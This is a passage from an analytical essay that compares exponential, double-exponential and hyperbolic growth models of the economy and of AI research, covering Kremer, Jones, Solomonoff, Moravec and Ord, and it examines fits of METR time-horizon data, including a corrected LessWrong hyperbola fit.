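Economists reached a similar coupling by thinking about the distant past. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two assumptions about population N and technology A. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. With a fixed amount of land, output is AN^α, where α is below 1, so income per person is A/N^(1 − α). Whenever income per person exceeds the subsistence level, population grows until income falls back to that level. N^(1 − α) is therefore proportional to A. Kremer suggests a third as a generous estimate of 1 − α, which is land's share of output. At that value, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

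Kremer's other assumption is that ideas are non-rival, meaning that inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. If each person has a fixed chance of making an invention, and inventions improve technology by a percentage, the growth rate of technology is cN for some constant c. The growth rate of population is then cN/(1 − α), and

dN/dt = (c/(1 − α)) N²

This is the power law with p = 2. More people produce more ideas, which feed more people.

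The economist Charles Jones argued that Kremer's research equation was too favourable to growth, and proposed dA/dt = cNA^φ with φ below 1. Kremer's version has φ = 1. With φ = 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Kremer showed that his result mostly survives this change. The growth exponent for population becomes 2 − (1 − α)(1 − φ), where 1 − α is the land share. With φ = 0, the exponent is 5/3 for a land share of a third and 1.9 for a land share of a tenth. At a land share of a third, the blow-up disappears only if φ is −2 or lower, so that each doubling of technology cuts the amount a researcher adds to it by at least three quarters.

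Jones's equation doesn't produce a blow-up if population doesn't respond to technology. With population N constant, the growth exponent for technology is φ, which is below 1, so its growth rate falls. If N grows at a constant rate n for reasons unrelated to technology, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ). For example, 1% population growth and φ = 0.5 give 2% growth in technology for as long as population keeps growing. The research equation is the same in all three cases, so the blow-up comes from the link from technology back to population. Open Philanthropy argues that this link ended around 1880, when families in developed countries began having fewer children as incomes rose.

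### AI as the research workforce

Recent models of AI research restore the link by letting AI systems do the research. They start from a fuller version of Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1.

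Now let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI systems do all the research, labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, L = CA. As Ord shows, substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute held constant, p = 1 + λ − β, so a blow-up requires λ to exceed β. Doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard to achieve. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, p is 1.1 and efficiency blows up. If β is 0.7 instead, p is 0.9 and the growth rate falls, even though the AI systems are improving themselves. These values are illustrative, and a later section covers the measured ones.

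If compute also grows, a stacked trend is combined with feedback. In one example, efficiency initially grows 3x a year, λ is 0.6, and compute grows 5x a year for unrelated reasons. With β at 0.5, the growth in compute brings the blow-up forward from 9.1 years to 2.4. With β at 0.6, where constant compute would give an exponential, efficiency follows a double exponential. With β at 0.7, there is still no blow-up, but efficiency growth speeds up until it levels off at nearly 16,000-fold a year. Below the threshold for a blow-up, then, adding an outside trend to feedback only raises the base of growth, though the increase can be enormous.

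Ord notes that these equations describe an explosion in efficiency, and so in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. The equations also assume that each improvement takes effect immediately, with no delay for building and training the next system.

### Infinite growth rates and infinite output

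The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of explosion. In a Type I explosion, such as a double exponential, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, such as a hyperbola, output becomes infinite on a particular date. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, adopts these labels and also lists less dramatic possibilities, such as a permanent rise or fall in the growth rate.

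Which type automation produces depends on what machines automate. Suppose first that they do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves at a constant rate that the economy doesn't affect. Output is then technology multiplied by capital, and society reinvests a share of it in more capital. The growth rate of capital rises in proportion to technology, so growth accelerates forever but stays finite at any given time. This is the equation dx/dt = axy, where x is capital and y is technology, which grows exponentially regardless of x.

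Suppose instead that machines do all the research, so that dA/dt = KA^φ, where K is capital. Capital accumulates from output, which is proportional to A. If φ is 0, capital and technology each add to the other in proportion to their own level, and growth settles into an exponential. If φ is above 0, the growth rates of both keep rising, and Aghion and colleagues show that they rise fast enough for a Type II explosion. In the one-variable version, dA/dt = A^(1 + φ), the blow-up occurs at time 1/(φA₀^φ), which is the blow-up formula with k = 1 and p = 1 + φ.

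A blow-up doesn't always require full automation. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy where machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, φ is 0.5, and machines can partly make up for scarce human labour. Over time, a 1% rise in capital leads to a 1% rise in technology. If a 1% rise in technology then leads to more than a 1% rise in capital, the loop amplifies itself and output becomes infinite. (In a note on his own copy of the chapter, Jones marks the last step of the printed proof as wrong and credits Trammell with a correct one.) However, if machine work is a poor substitute for the remaining human tasks, those tasks hold back total output and growth rates do not explode.

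Aghion and colleagues read Vinge's 1993 essay as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil's 2045 date as predicting a Type I explosion. They are probably right about Kurzweil, but their reading of Vinge is hard to reconcile with his later statement that a singularity need not involve anything becoming infinite.

### Does an infinite prediction refute the model?

No economy can produce infinite output from finite resources, so a model that implies infinite output must be false somewhere. Open Philanthropy quotes the economist Robert Solow, who accepted that a quantity might eventually pass any limit but thought it quite different to claim that it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

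Some economists have gone further and used the impossibility of infinity to choose the equation. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper on the growth of knowledge that requires knowledge not to become infinite at any finite future date and not to have been zero at any finite past date. For dx/dt = kx^p, only p = 1 meets both requirements. With the values in the table, p = 1.1 fails because x becomes infinite 29 years from now, and p = 0.9 fails because x was zero 29 years ago. Hardly anyone would reject a model of slowing growth because it reaches zero when run backwards, and the case for rejecting p = 1.1 because it reaches infinity is no stronger. Sandberg calls it unwarranted to demand that a model hold for all time.

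Exponential growth would also fail a strict version of the test. Growth of 2% a year multiplies an economy by 10^86 in ten thousand years. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the resources it could reach would grow only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. Economists still use exponentials because they claim only that the curve fits for a limited period. Open Philanthropy makes the same defence of hyperbolic models. It adds that the mechanism gives some idea of where the model would stop working, because reinvestment can't keep raising output once people are using their resources in the best possible way.

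This reply rebuts the claim that a predicted infinity refutes the model everywhere. But if the model fails before T, then T is not the date of anything the model describes correctly. How informative T still is depends on where the ceiling is and on the growth exponent.

Adding a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting size to the p = 2 hyperbola from the table gives dx/dt = 0.347x²(1 − x/1,000). The plain hyperbola becomes infinite after 2.9 years, when the capped version has reached only 185. The capped version passes 500 five days later and 990 within another six days. It never becomes infinite, but T still gives the date of its rapid growth to within a couple of weeks.

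With p = 1.1 and the same kind of ceiling, the capped curve passes 500 after about 14.5 years, while T is 29 years from the start, so the transition is over long before T. A hyperbola without a ceiling reaches a level M when a fraction (x₀/M)^(p − 1) of the initial time to T remains. That fraction is 0.1% for p = 2 and M = 1,000, but 50% for p = 1.1. A blow-up date therefore approximates the date of a real transition only if the ceiling is very high or p is well above 1.

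A ceiling may lie far below any physical limit. Ord's candidates include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the information missing from training data. One component could also become infinite while the total stays finite. If a job is half thinking and half physical work, infinitely fast thinking only halves the time it takes. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such bottlenecks "weak links" and expects them to slow an AI-driven acceleration, though he thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible.

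The limit might also apply to the growth rate rather than the level, which would turn a hyperbola into an exponential. Open Philanthropy gives an economic example in which machines do all the work and technology has reached its maximum. Output is then proportional to capital, and the economy grows exponentially at a rate set by how much it reinvests. That growth could still be very fast.

Some measures can sensibly become infinite. Ord's example is the average time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, then becomes infinite in year five simply because the system stops making mistakes. This is an exact hyperbola, 50/(5 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. The infinity remains if we take logarithms, because ln x becomes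 infinite on the same date as x, but it disappears if we measure the success rate, which only rises from 90% to 100%.

Another reason Kendiukhov gives for using models that reach infinity is that they give an unambiguous date, whereas people can argue about which finite level of AI counts as a singularity. That is true, but an unambiguous date can still be a bad forecast. Kendiukhov also claims that only models with a finite-time singularity can describe several regimes of extreme acceleration, but the double exponential is a counterexample.

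### The knife-edge argument

There is also a theoretical argument against expecting exponential growth to last. In dx/dt = kx^p, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. If p is 1.0001, the quantity becomes infinite in finite time, and if p is 0.9999, its growth rate eventually falls towards zero. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Open Philanthropy cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models need a condition of this kind to produce steady exponential growth. According to this argument, growth will eventually either explode or stagnate unless something forces p to be exactly 1.

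Copying, though, can make p exactly 1 without fine-tuning. Two identical factories make twice as much as one, and twice as many bacteria have twice as many offspring. The argument that p = 1 requires fine-tuning is stronger for ideas, since non-rivalry raises the exponent, the exhaustion of easy discoveries lowers it, and there is no obvious reason for the two effects to cancel.

Economists have looked for such a reason. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep entering and spread research effort more thinly, at just the rate that keeps growth exponential. Open Philanthropy finds some of the model's implications implausible, including that the number of firms has to grow faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Open Philanthropy still takes the model as slight evidence that market pressures could keep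 an economy's growth close to exponential.

Ord questions the premise that feedback follows a power law. If the form of f is unknown, there is some chance that it is x ln x or a similar function, which would produce growth that is neither exponential nor singular. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they benefited weakly from one another's work. He admits that the range of such functions is narrow, since multiplying x ln x by x^(−0.01), to represent ideas getting very slightly harder to find, is enough to make the growth rate eventually fall towards zero.

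The knife edge matters only in the very long run. A millionfold increase in x raises its growth rate by just 15% if p = 1.01 and lowers it by 13% if p = 0.99. Both cases are so close to exponential over that range that assuming p = 1 introduces only a small error. The knife-edge argument depends on what happens as x goes to infinity, where defenders of hyperbolic models say their equations stop applying. They can't dismiss that region when critics object to infinite output and then rely on it to rule out exponential growth.

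## Feedback loops that take time

In the feedback equations so far, every improvement raises the growth rate immediately. In practice, engineers have to design a faster chip, manufacture it and install it before anyone can use it to design the next one. The generation time is the time it takes to go around such a loop once. Growth through a loop can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

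### Faster researchers, shorter generations

Suppose computers do all the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The computers then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes.

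Ord credits this model to Solomonoff, but it simplifies what Solomonoff wrote. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out the model of researchers and computing prices from the previous section in two equations, which contain no generations:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and machine, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending. A is (ln 2)/4, so the price of computing halves every four years at first. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and the c² term produces the blow-up. He estimated that machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists would cost $100 million by about 2025. If the software existed by then, spending $10 million a year would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later.

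These equations assume that a hundred times as many researchers would halve the price of computing in a hundredth of the time. In Ord's version, the researchers think faster, which is a more plausible way to shorten a project than adding people. Solomonoff suspected that his equations understated the effect, because the parts of one large machine would share ideas far better than separate people do, but better communication doesn't shorten the time a factory takes to make a chip.

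Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a community at least a hundred times as large. By his equations, the community reaches a hundred times its starting size only about six weeks before the blow-up, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. If the price could never halve in less than a year, there would be no blow-up, but the community would still grow a hundredfold, in 13.7 years instead of 10.9. With a two-year minimum, it would take 18.5 years.

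A singularity can occur even if speed increases by far less than a factor of two in each generation. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that computers produce knowledge, W, at a rate proportional to their speed, V. He first set V = e^W, because each innovation multiplies the effect of the others, but then judged this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. The weaker assumption V = W² still leads to a singularity, while V = W gives only exponential growth.

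Counting each unit of knowledge as one generation helps to explain the difference. The nth generation then takes a time proportional to 1/V(n). If the first takes two years and V = n², all the generations together take 2(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 3.3 years. If V = n, the total is 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit.

In 1999, Moravec couldn't find where between W and W² the singularity appears. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found the ladder of logarithmic factors described in the previous section. Ord restates the condition in terms of generations. For a singularity to occur, the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor that grows slightly faster than n ln n, n ln n ln(ln n) and every later function in that series. A factor of n^1.01 is enough.

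### Loops of fixed length

Ord's own argument starts with a loop that always takes the same time. If xₙ is the level of AI ability after n trips round the loop, then

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + f(xₙ)

where f gives the improvement from one trip. Before any given date there have been only finitely many trips, and each has added a finite amount. The total is therefore finite however fast f grows.

If a feedback loop adds f(x) = x² to the level x once a year, a starting level of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, so the growth is double exponential. The solution to the differential equation dx/dt = x², starting from the same level, becomes infinite after one year, when the yearly loop has only reached 2.

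If each loop takes a fixed amount of time, every f that grows faster than in proportion to x produces superexponential growth without a singularity. In the differential equations, only x ln x and a few close relatives do. Ord therefore treats superexponential growth without a singularity as the default for AI that improves AI.

Delay makes much less difference to ordinary exponential growth. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest. After 50 years, continuous reinvestment would give about $739,000 and yearly reinvestment about $711,000. Economists can usually ignore a 4% gap, which may be why growth models so often leave out how long the loop takes.

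### When loops get shorter

If the generation time can change, a singularity becomes possible again. Let dₙ be the duration of the nth trip. By Ord's Singularity Theorem, x becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + ... has a finite total and the gains from the trips add up to infinity. The same two conditions applied to chains of technologies.

Meeting one requirement does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. Suppose that both loops start at a level of 1 and that the first trip around each takes a year.

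In one feedback loop, the nth trip around takes 1/n years and multiplies x by 2^x. If x starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four trips, or 25 months. But the total time taken, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... years, grows without limit, so only finitely many trips finish by any given date, and x is still finite then.

In the other loop, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to x. All the trips together take about 100.6 years, and their gains add up to infinity, so this loop has a singularity. Yet one year before the singularity, x is only about 460, and one day before, it is only about 1,050. We therefore can't use the presence of a singularity to judge which process grows larger over any period that matters in practice.

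The two sets of durations would also be very hard to tell apart by timing the loops. The first million loops take 14.4 years in total if the nth loop takes 1/n years, and 13.5 years if it takes 1/n^1.01 years.

### Generation time and doubling time

The doubling time depends on both how long a loop takes and how much it multiplies x. If a loop takes time d and multiplies x by m, the doubling time is d/log₂ m. A one-second loop that doubles x therefore has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it.

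The doubling time can therefore shrink toward zero even if the generation time never changes. In the yearly loop with f(x) = x², the doubling time is 12 months in the first trip, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. It roughly halves every year, so it tends to zero only as time goes to infinity. The fifth trip alone contains almost eleven doublings. A forecaster who mistakenly thought that the doubling time halved with every doubling would add 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... years and predict a singularity after two years.

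Ord writes that only generation time can set the threshold for a singularity. This is a little too strong, because the earlier test, which requires the doubling time to reach zero at a finite date and fall fast enough on the way, also gives the right answer. Using generation time has the advantage of making the test a question about physical processes. Some forecasts, such as the AI 2027 scenario, make each doubling of AI ability a fixed fraction shorter than the last. If that pattern continued until the blow-up date, people or machines would eventually have to design, build and start using a new system in less than a second.

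The choice of measure matters for the same reason. An AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, could in principle grow without limit. But Ord points out that time horizon measures duration, not speed, so a longer time horizon does not by itself shorten the next loop.

### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity. Growth instead becomes linear if each trip around the loop adds a fixed amount to x, or exponential if each trip multiplies x by a fixed factor. Ord considers the exponential case quite plausible for AI research.

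The table applies a floor to the series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., with ability doubling on every trip. Without feedback, ability would double every two years (1.41x a year) and reach 32 after ten years.

| Shortest possible loop | Growth per year at the floor | Size at year 4 | Size at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2x | 8 | 512 |
| Three months | 16x | 32 | 540 million |
| One month | 4,096x | 64 | 3 × 10^23 |
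| One day | about 10^110x | 2,048 | about 10^663 |
| None | no limit | infinite | none |

With a floor, feedback eventually has the same effect as stacking, which is to raise the base of an exponential. The increase can be enormous, but it depends on the floor, which a forecaster would have to estimate from the details of research and manufacturing. At year 4, when the model without a floor predicts infinity, a process with a one-month floor has grown only 64-fold.

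A minimum time per trip around the loop isn't enough to make growth exponential. If the gain per trip keeps rising, as with f(x) = x², growth is still double exponential. For growth to settle to an exponential, the factor by which one trip multiplies ability must also be limited.

Ord combines the floor with an upper limit on ability and gets four phases, numbered 0 to 3. In phase 0, human researchers drive exponential growth. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is superexponential. In phase 2, the generation time has reached its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster. In phase 3, ability approaches its limit and the curve flattens into an S-shape.

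For example, suppose that each loop takes eleven months of research and a one-month training run, and doubles ability. In phase 0, ability doubles every year. If AI speeds up the research without limit but can't shorten the training run, the loop approaches one month, and in phase 2 ability grows 4,096x a year. A hyperbola could fit phase 1 well except near its end, because Ord notes that the growth rate rises more and more slowly there, while in a hyperbola it rises faster and faster.

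Phase 1 may already have begun. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a guess by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic.

### Short loops, long loops and overlapping loops

The many feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. According to Ord, an AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving how developers train a new model takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades.

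Ord argues that the short loops, which might seem to avoid the floor, would soon stop producing gains. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve for a while, but the model itself stays the same. In the theorem's terms, the gains from these loops have a finite total. This is a judgement about how much scaffolds can achieve, not a measurement. If it is wrong, a fast loop could produce enormous growth however slow chip factories are. But it wouldn't produce a singularity unless its trips kept getting shorter, because only finitely many one-second trips fit before any given date. Ord expects even the short loops to need some minimum time.

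Long loops could also get shorter. Ord discusses work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on AI systems that make their own training faster. If each new system could train its successor sufficiently faster than it was trained itself, and this continued forever, the training times would add up to a finite total. Ord expects training times to reach a limit instead, and Eth and Davidson do not claim that the improvements could go on indefinitely.

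Ord's paper appeared in August 2026 and doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply yet. A natural objection is that real loops overlap. Laboratories start new projects before old ones finish, so improvements arrive steadily, and a continuous equation might describe them better than a staircase.

Overlap makes the curve smooth, but it doesn't remove the delay. Ord mentions an equation for this case, dx/dt = f(x(t − τ)), in which the rate of improvement depends on the level of ability a time τ earlier. Over any period of length τ, the right-hand side depends only on finite levels that x reached before the period began. So x is still finite at the end of that period, and of every later one. For example, if f(x) = x², the delay is one year and x is 1 up to the start, then x reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two and 13.3 after three.

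This result requires a minimum delay, not just an average one. Suppose the delays in the same example still average one year but follow an exponential distribution, so that a few improvements take effect almost immediately. Then x becomes infinite after about 2.8 years. The quick improvements speed up later quick improvements, and near the end they account for nearly all the growth. The objection about overlapping loops therefore succeeds only if some unlimited source of improvement has no minimum delay, and Ord expects every loop to have a minimum delay.

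### How far growth gets before the floor

Even if generation times have a minimum, a huge amount of growth could follow a hyperbola before they reach it. The amount depends on how strongly greater ability shortens the feedback loop.

In the series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., the generation time halves whenever ability doubles. Before the generation time reaches its minimum, ability can therefore grow by a factor of roughly the first generation time divided by that minimum. A fall from two years to one month allows only about 24-fold growth. For the hyperbola to remain accurate through a millionfold increase, the generation time would have to fall to about one minute. But if each generation multiplied ability by ten and made the next only 10% shorter, the fall from two years to one month would take about 30 generations, and ability would rise by a factor of 10^30.

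A blow-up date can also be a rough estimate of when growth takes off, even though nothing becomes infinite. Suppose the continuous model of ability x is dx/dt = x², which starts at x = 1 and blows up after one year, while the true process is a monthly loop that adds x²/12 each round. After a year, x is only 6.9, but after eighteen months it is 5.9 million, so the date is wrong by just a few months. However, the eighteenth round multiplies ability about 700-fold, and the next would multiply it by nearly half a million. If there is a limit to what one round of research can achieve, growth would be much slower than this after the first year.

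Ord doesn't conclude that growth without a singularity would be safe or manageable. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial model training and the reinforcement learning that follows. These reports would provide information that a chart of AI ability can't. In the table, the processes with floors of three months, one month and one day are identical for the first three years and nine months, but by year 10 the fastest is more than 10^650 times as large as the slowest.

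## How to tell a hyperbola from an exponential in data

Most published singularity dates come from fitting a curve to past values, without measuring the feedback that would produce a singularity. Such a fit gives a date whatever the data look like, so an analyst needs tests that could reject a hyperbola in favor of an exponential.

### Straight-line tests

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) relies on the plot of 1/x against time from the first section. Nielsen argues that a simple hyperbola has no moment of take-off, however sudden the rise looks on an ordinary chart, because it is a straight line on this plot.

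*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018), also by Nielsen, says the test needs good data over a sufficiently large range. Once x has risen a hundredfold, 1/x is 1% of its first value on any curve, so the recent data, which matter most for estimating T, lie almost on the axis. A bend in the plot of 1/x doesn't rule out a blow-up. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) describes "pseudo-hyperbolic" curves, which become infinite on a particular date although their reciprocals don't follow a straight line. For a hyperbola with q other than 1, the plot of 1/g from the second section is better.

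Another test leaves the date out entirely. If dx/dt = kx^p, then

ln g = ln k + (p − 1) ln x

An analyst can regress the logarithm of the growth rate on the logarithm of the level. The slope is zero for an exponential and p − 1 for a hyperbola.

Growth rates are noisy because each one comes from the difference between two measurements. If a quantity grows by 50% between measurements that each have a typical error of 20%, the error in the growth rate is about 70% of the growth rate itself. Such errors also bias the apparent relationship between growth rate and level. If one measurement is too high, growth looks too fast before it and too slow after it. Pairing each growth rate with the level at the end of its interval therefore makes feedback appear where there is none, while pairing it with the level at the start hides real feedback.

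Even a reliable slope doesn't prove feedback, because the level usually rises over time. The growth rate of Ord's curve e^(0.05t²) depends only on the date, but regressing it on the level would still give a positive slope.

### How a hyperbola turns into an exponential

In the hyperbola H = C/(T − t)^q, a larger exponent q means weaker feedback. The curve solves dH/dt = kH^(1 + 1/q), which is the power law from the third section with p = 1 + 1/q. So dH/dt is proportional to H² when q = 1, to H^1.5 when q = 2, and to H^1.1 when q = 10.

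As q increases, p approaches 1 and the hyperbola approaches an exponential. The growth rate of C/(T − t)^q is q/(T − t). If τ is the reciprocal of the growth rate at time 0, then T = qτ, and

H(t)/H(0) = (1 − t/(qτ))^(−q)

The logarithm of the right-hand side is t/τ + t²/(2qτ²) + ..., and every term after the first vanishes as q goes to infinity. The curve therefore tends to exp(t/τ), while its blow-up date, qτ, goes to infinity.

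When the exponent q is free to vary, a hyperbola always fits at least as well as an exponential, because the exponential is its limiting case as q grows. A better fit is therefore almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of hyperbolic growth. If the fit keeps improving as q increases, it is approaching an exponential, even though each fitted hyperbola still gives a finite date for the singularity.

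The growth rate of a hyperbola is proportional to H^(1/q), so a larger q makes it rise less over a given range of H. AI time horizons in METR's series rose roughly 4,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Over that range, the growth rate increases 4,000-fold if q = 1, 63-fold if q = 2 and 16-fold if q = 3. If q = 40, it increases by only 23%, which would be very hard to detect.

### Comparing fits on equal terms

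A comparison of two curves is valid only if both are fitted with the same measure of error. Suppose a curve misses every point by 10% in a series that grows 4,000-fold. In raw units, the miss at the end is 4,000 times as large as the miss at the start, and a least-squares fit, which squares the errors, gives it 16 million times the weight. A fit to logarithms gives both misses equal weight. Either method can be reasonable, although logarithms suit data whose uncertainty is proportional to their size.

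Extra parameters need a penalty, because a more flexible curve can fit noise. Under Akaike's information criterion, a standard penalty, adding one parameter to a fit with 11 data points is worthwhile only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 17%. A stricter check is to hold back the latest data, fit each curve to the rest and compare how well the curves predict the data held back.

An analyst can check whether the data contain information about T by trying a range of dates, refitting the other parameters for each one and recording the error. If the error is lowest at some date and rises on both sides, the fit has an interior optimum. If the error keeps falling as T gets later, the best date is just the last one tried, and extending the search would move it later.

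### What METR's time horizon measures

Time horizons are an attractive target for such fits because they have no built-in ceiling. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out a shell script from four file names. Others took eight hours or more, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and each AI model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers scored every attempt as a pass or a fail and fitted

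probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes, and the task length for an 80% chance of success was about 15 minutes.

METR (2026) warned in January that a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the system can work by itself. AI systems usually finish much faster than people. The time horizon also depends on whose labour is measured. On a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

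A time horizon can become infinite even if nothing else does. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system with at least a 50% success rate on every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. They infer that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential. This follows from the definition, which doesn't specify how the horizon grows before it becomes infinite. Suppose one model's success rate levels off at 49% on very long tasks and its successor's levels off at 51%. That two-point improvement makes the horizon jump from finite to infinite, with no feedback and no hyperbolic growth beforehand.

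The choice of reliability target matters too. By METR's own method, the human testers had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring AI against human reliability at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. It concludes that a finite-time singularity is not yet well supported on METR's measure but has stronger support on the human-relative one. This difference is plausible because a human-relative horizon becomes infinite once AI matches people at every task length, even if both often fail. The same AI systems could therefore follow an exponential on one measure and a hyperbola on the other.

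### Errors at the top of the scale

A hyperbola and an exponential differ most at the latest data points, where time horizons are least reliable. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) examined the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, using a suite of around 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

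The formula can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Some of these errors would make an exponential look like a hyperbola by steepening the end of the curve. The longest estimated task times are probably too high on average, because an extreme high value in noisy data is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. METR's tentative correction for this would reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR also fixed a mistake in its method that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20% and tended to lower those of weak models.

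More flexible formulas don't necessarily predict better. METR repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, refitted several formulas to the rest, and tested how well each predicted the missing results. The best formula gave all AI models the same slope, β, so estimating a separate slope for each model had added more noise than information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) starts from such a shared-slope formula and offers an alternative that appears to predict success better overall. These comparisons address how to calculate each horizon, not the shape of the trend over time.

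### A hyperbola fitted to time horizons

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in 2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted C/(T − t)^q to METR's time horizons, by analogy with physical quantities that diverge this way near a phase transition. The fitted singularity date, T, was November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. Even with q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of that of an exponential fit, and it kept falling as q increased, until q reached 40.

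Another contributor checked the code and found that the first contributor had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then judged both by their errors on the raw values. This put the exponential at a disadvantage on the latest and largest horizons, which dominate raw errors. When the second contributor fitted both curves to the raw values, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The hyperbola did far worse when fitted to logarithms. The first contributor accepted the correction and added it to the post.

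The nesting result would have raised doubts even without the code, because a fit that keeps improving up to q = 40 is approaching an exponential. The dates were further evidence of this, since each extra unit of q postponed the singularity by about six months, from May 2027 at q = 4 to December 2027 at q = 5. If that pattern continued, the singularity would fall around 2046 at q = 40.

The near dates therefore came from the decision to keep q at 3 or below. The contributor argued that exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and that a singularity should follow within months of a one-month time horizon. The second reason relied on an interpretation of a METR researcher's forecast, but the researcher replied that he hadn't meant that. The contributor also noted that the date for q = 3 almost coincides with the 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026, but this means little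 because changing q by 1 moves the date by half a year.

We can use later models to test the published fits on data that neither contributor had. The table extends the fits to the release dates of two of these models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fitted to raw values | 3.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | none (after T) | none (after T) |
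| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.4 hours | 21 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.0 hours | 10 hours |
| METR's estimate | 4.8 hours | 12 hours |

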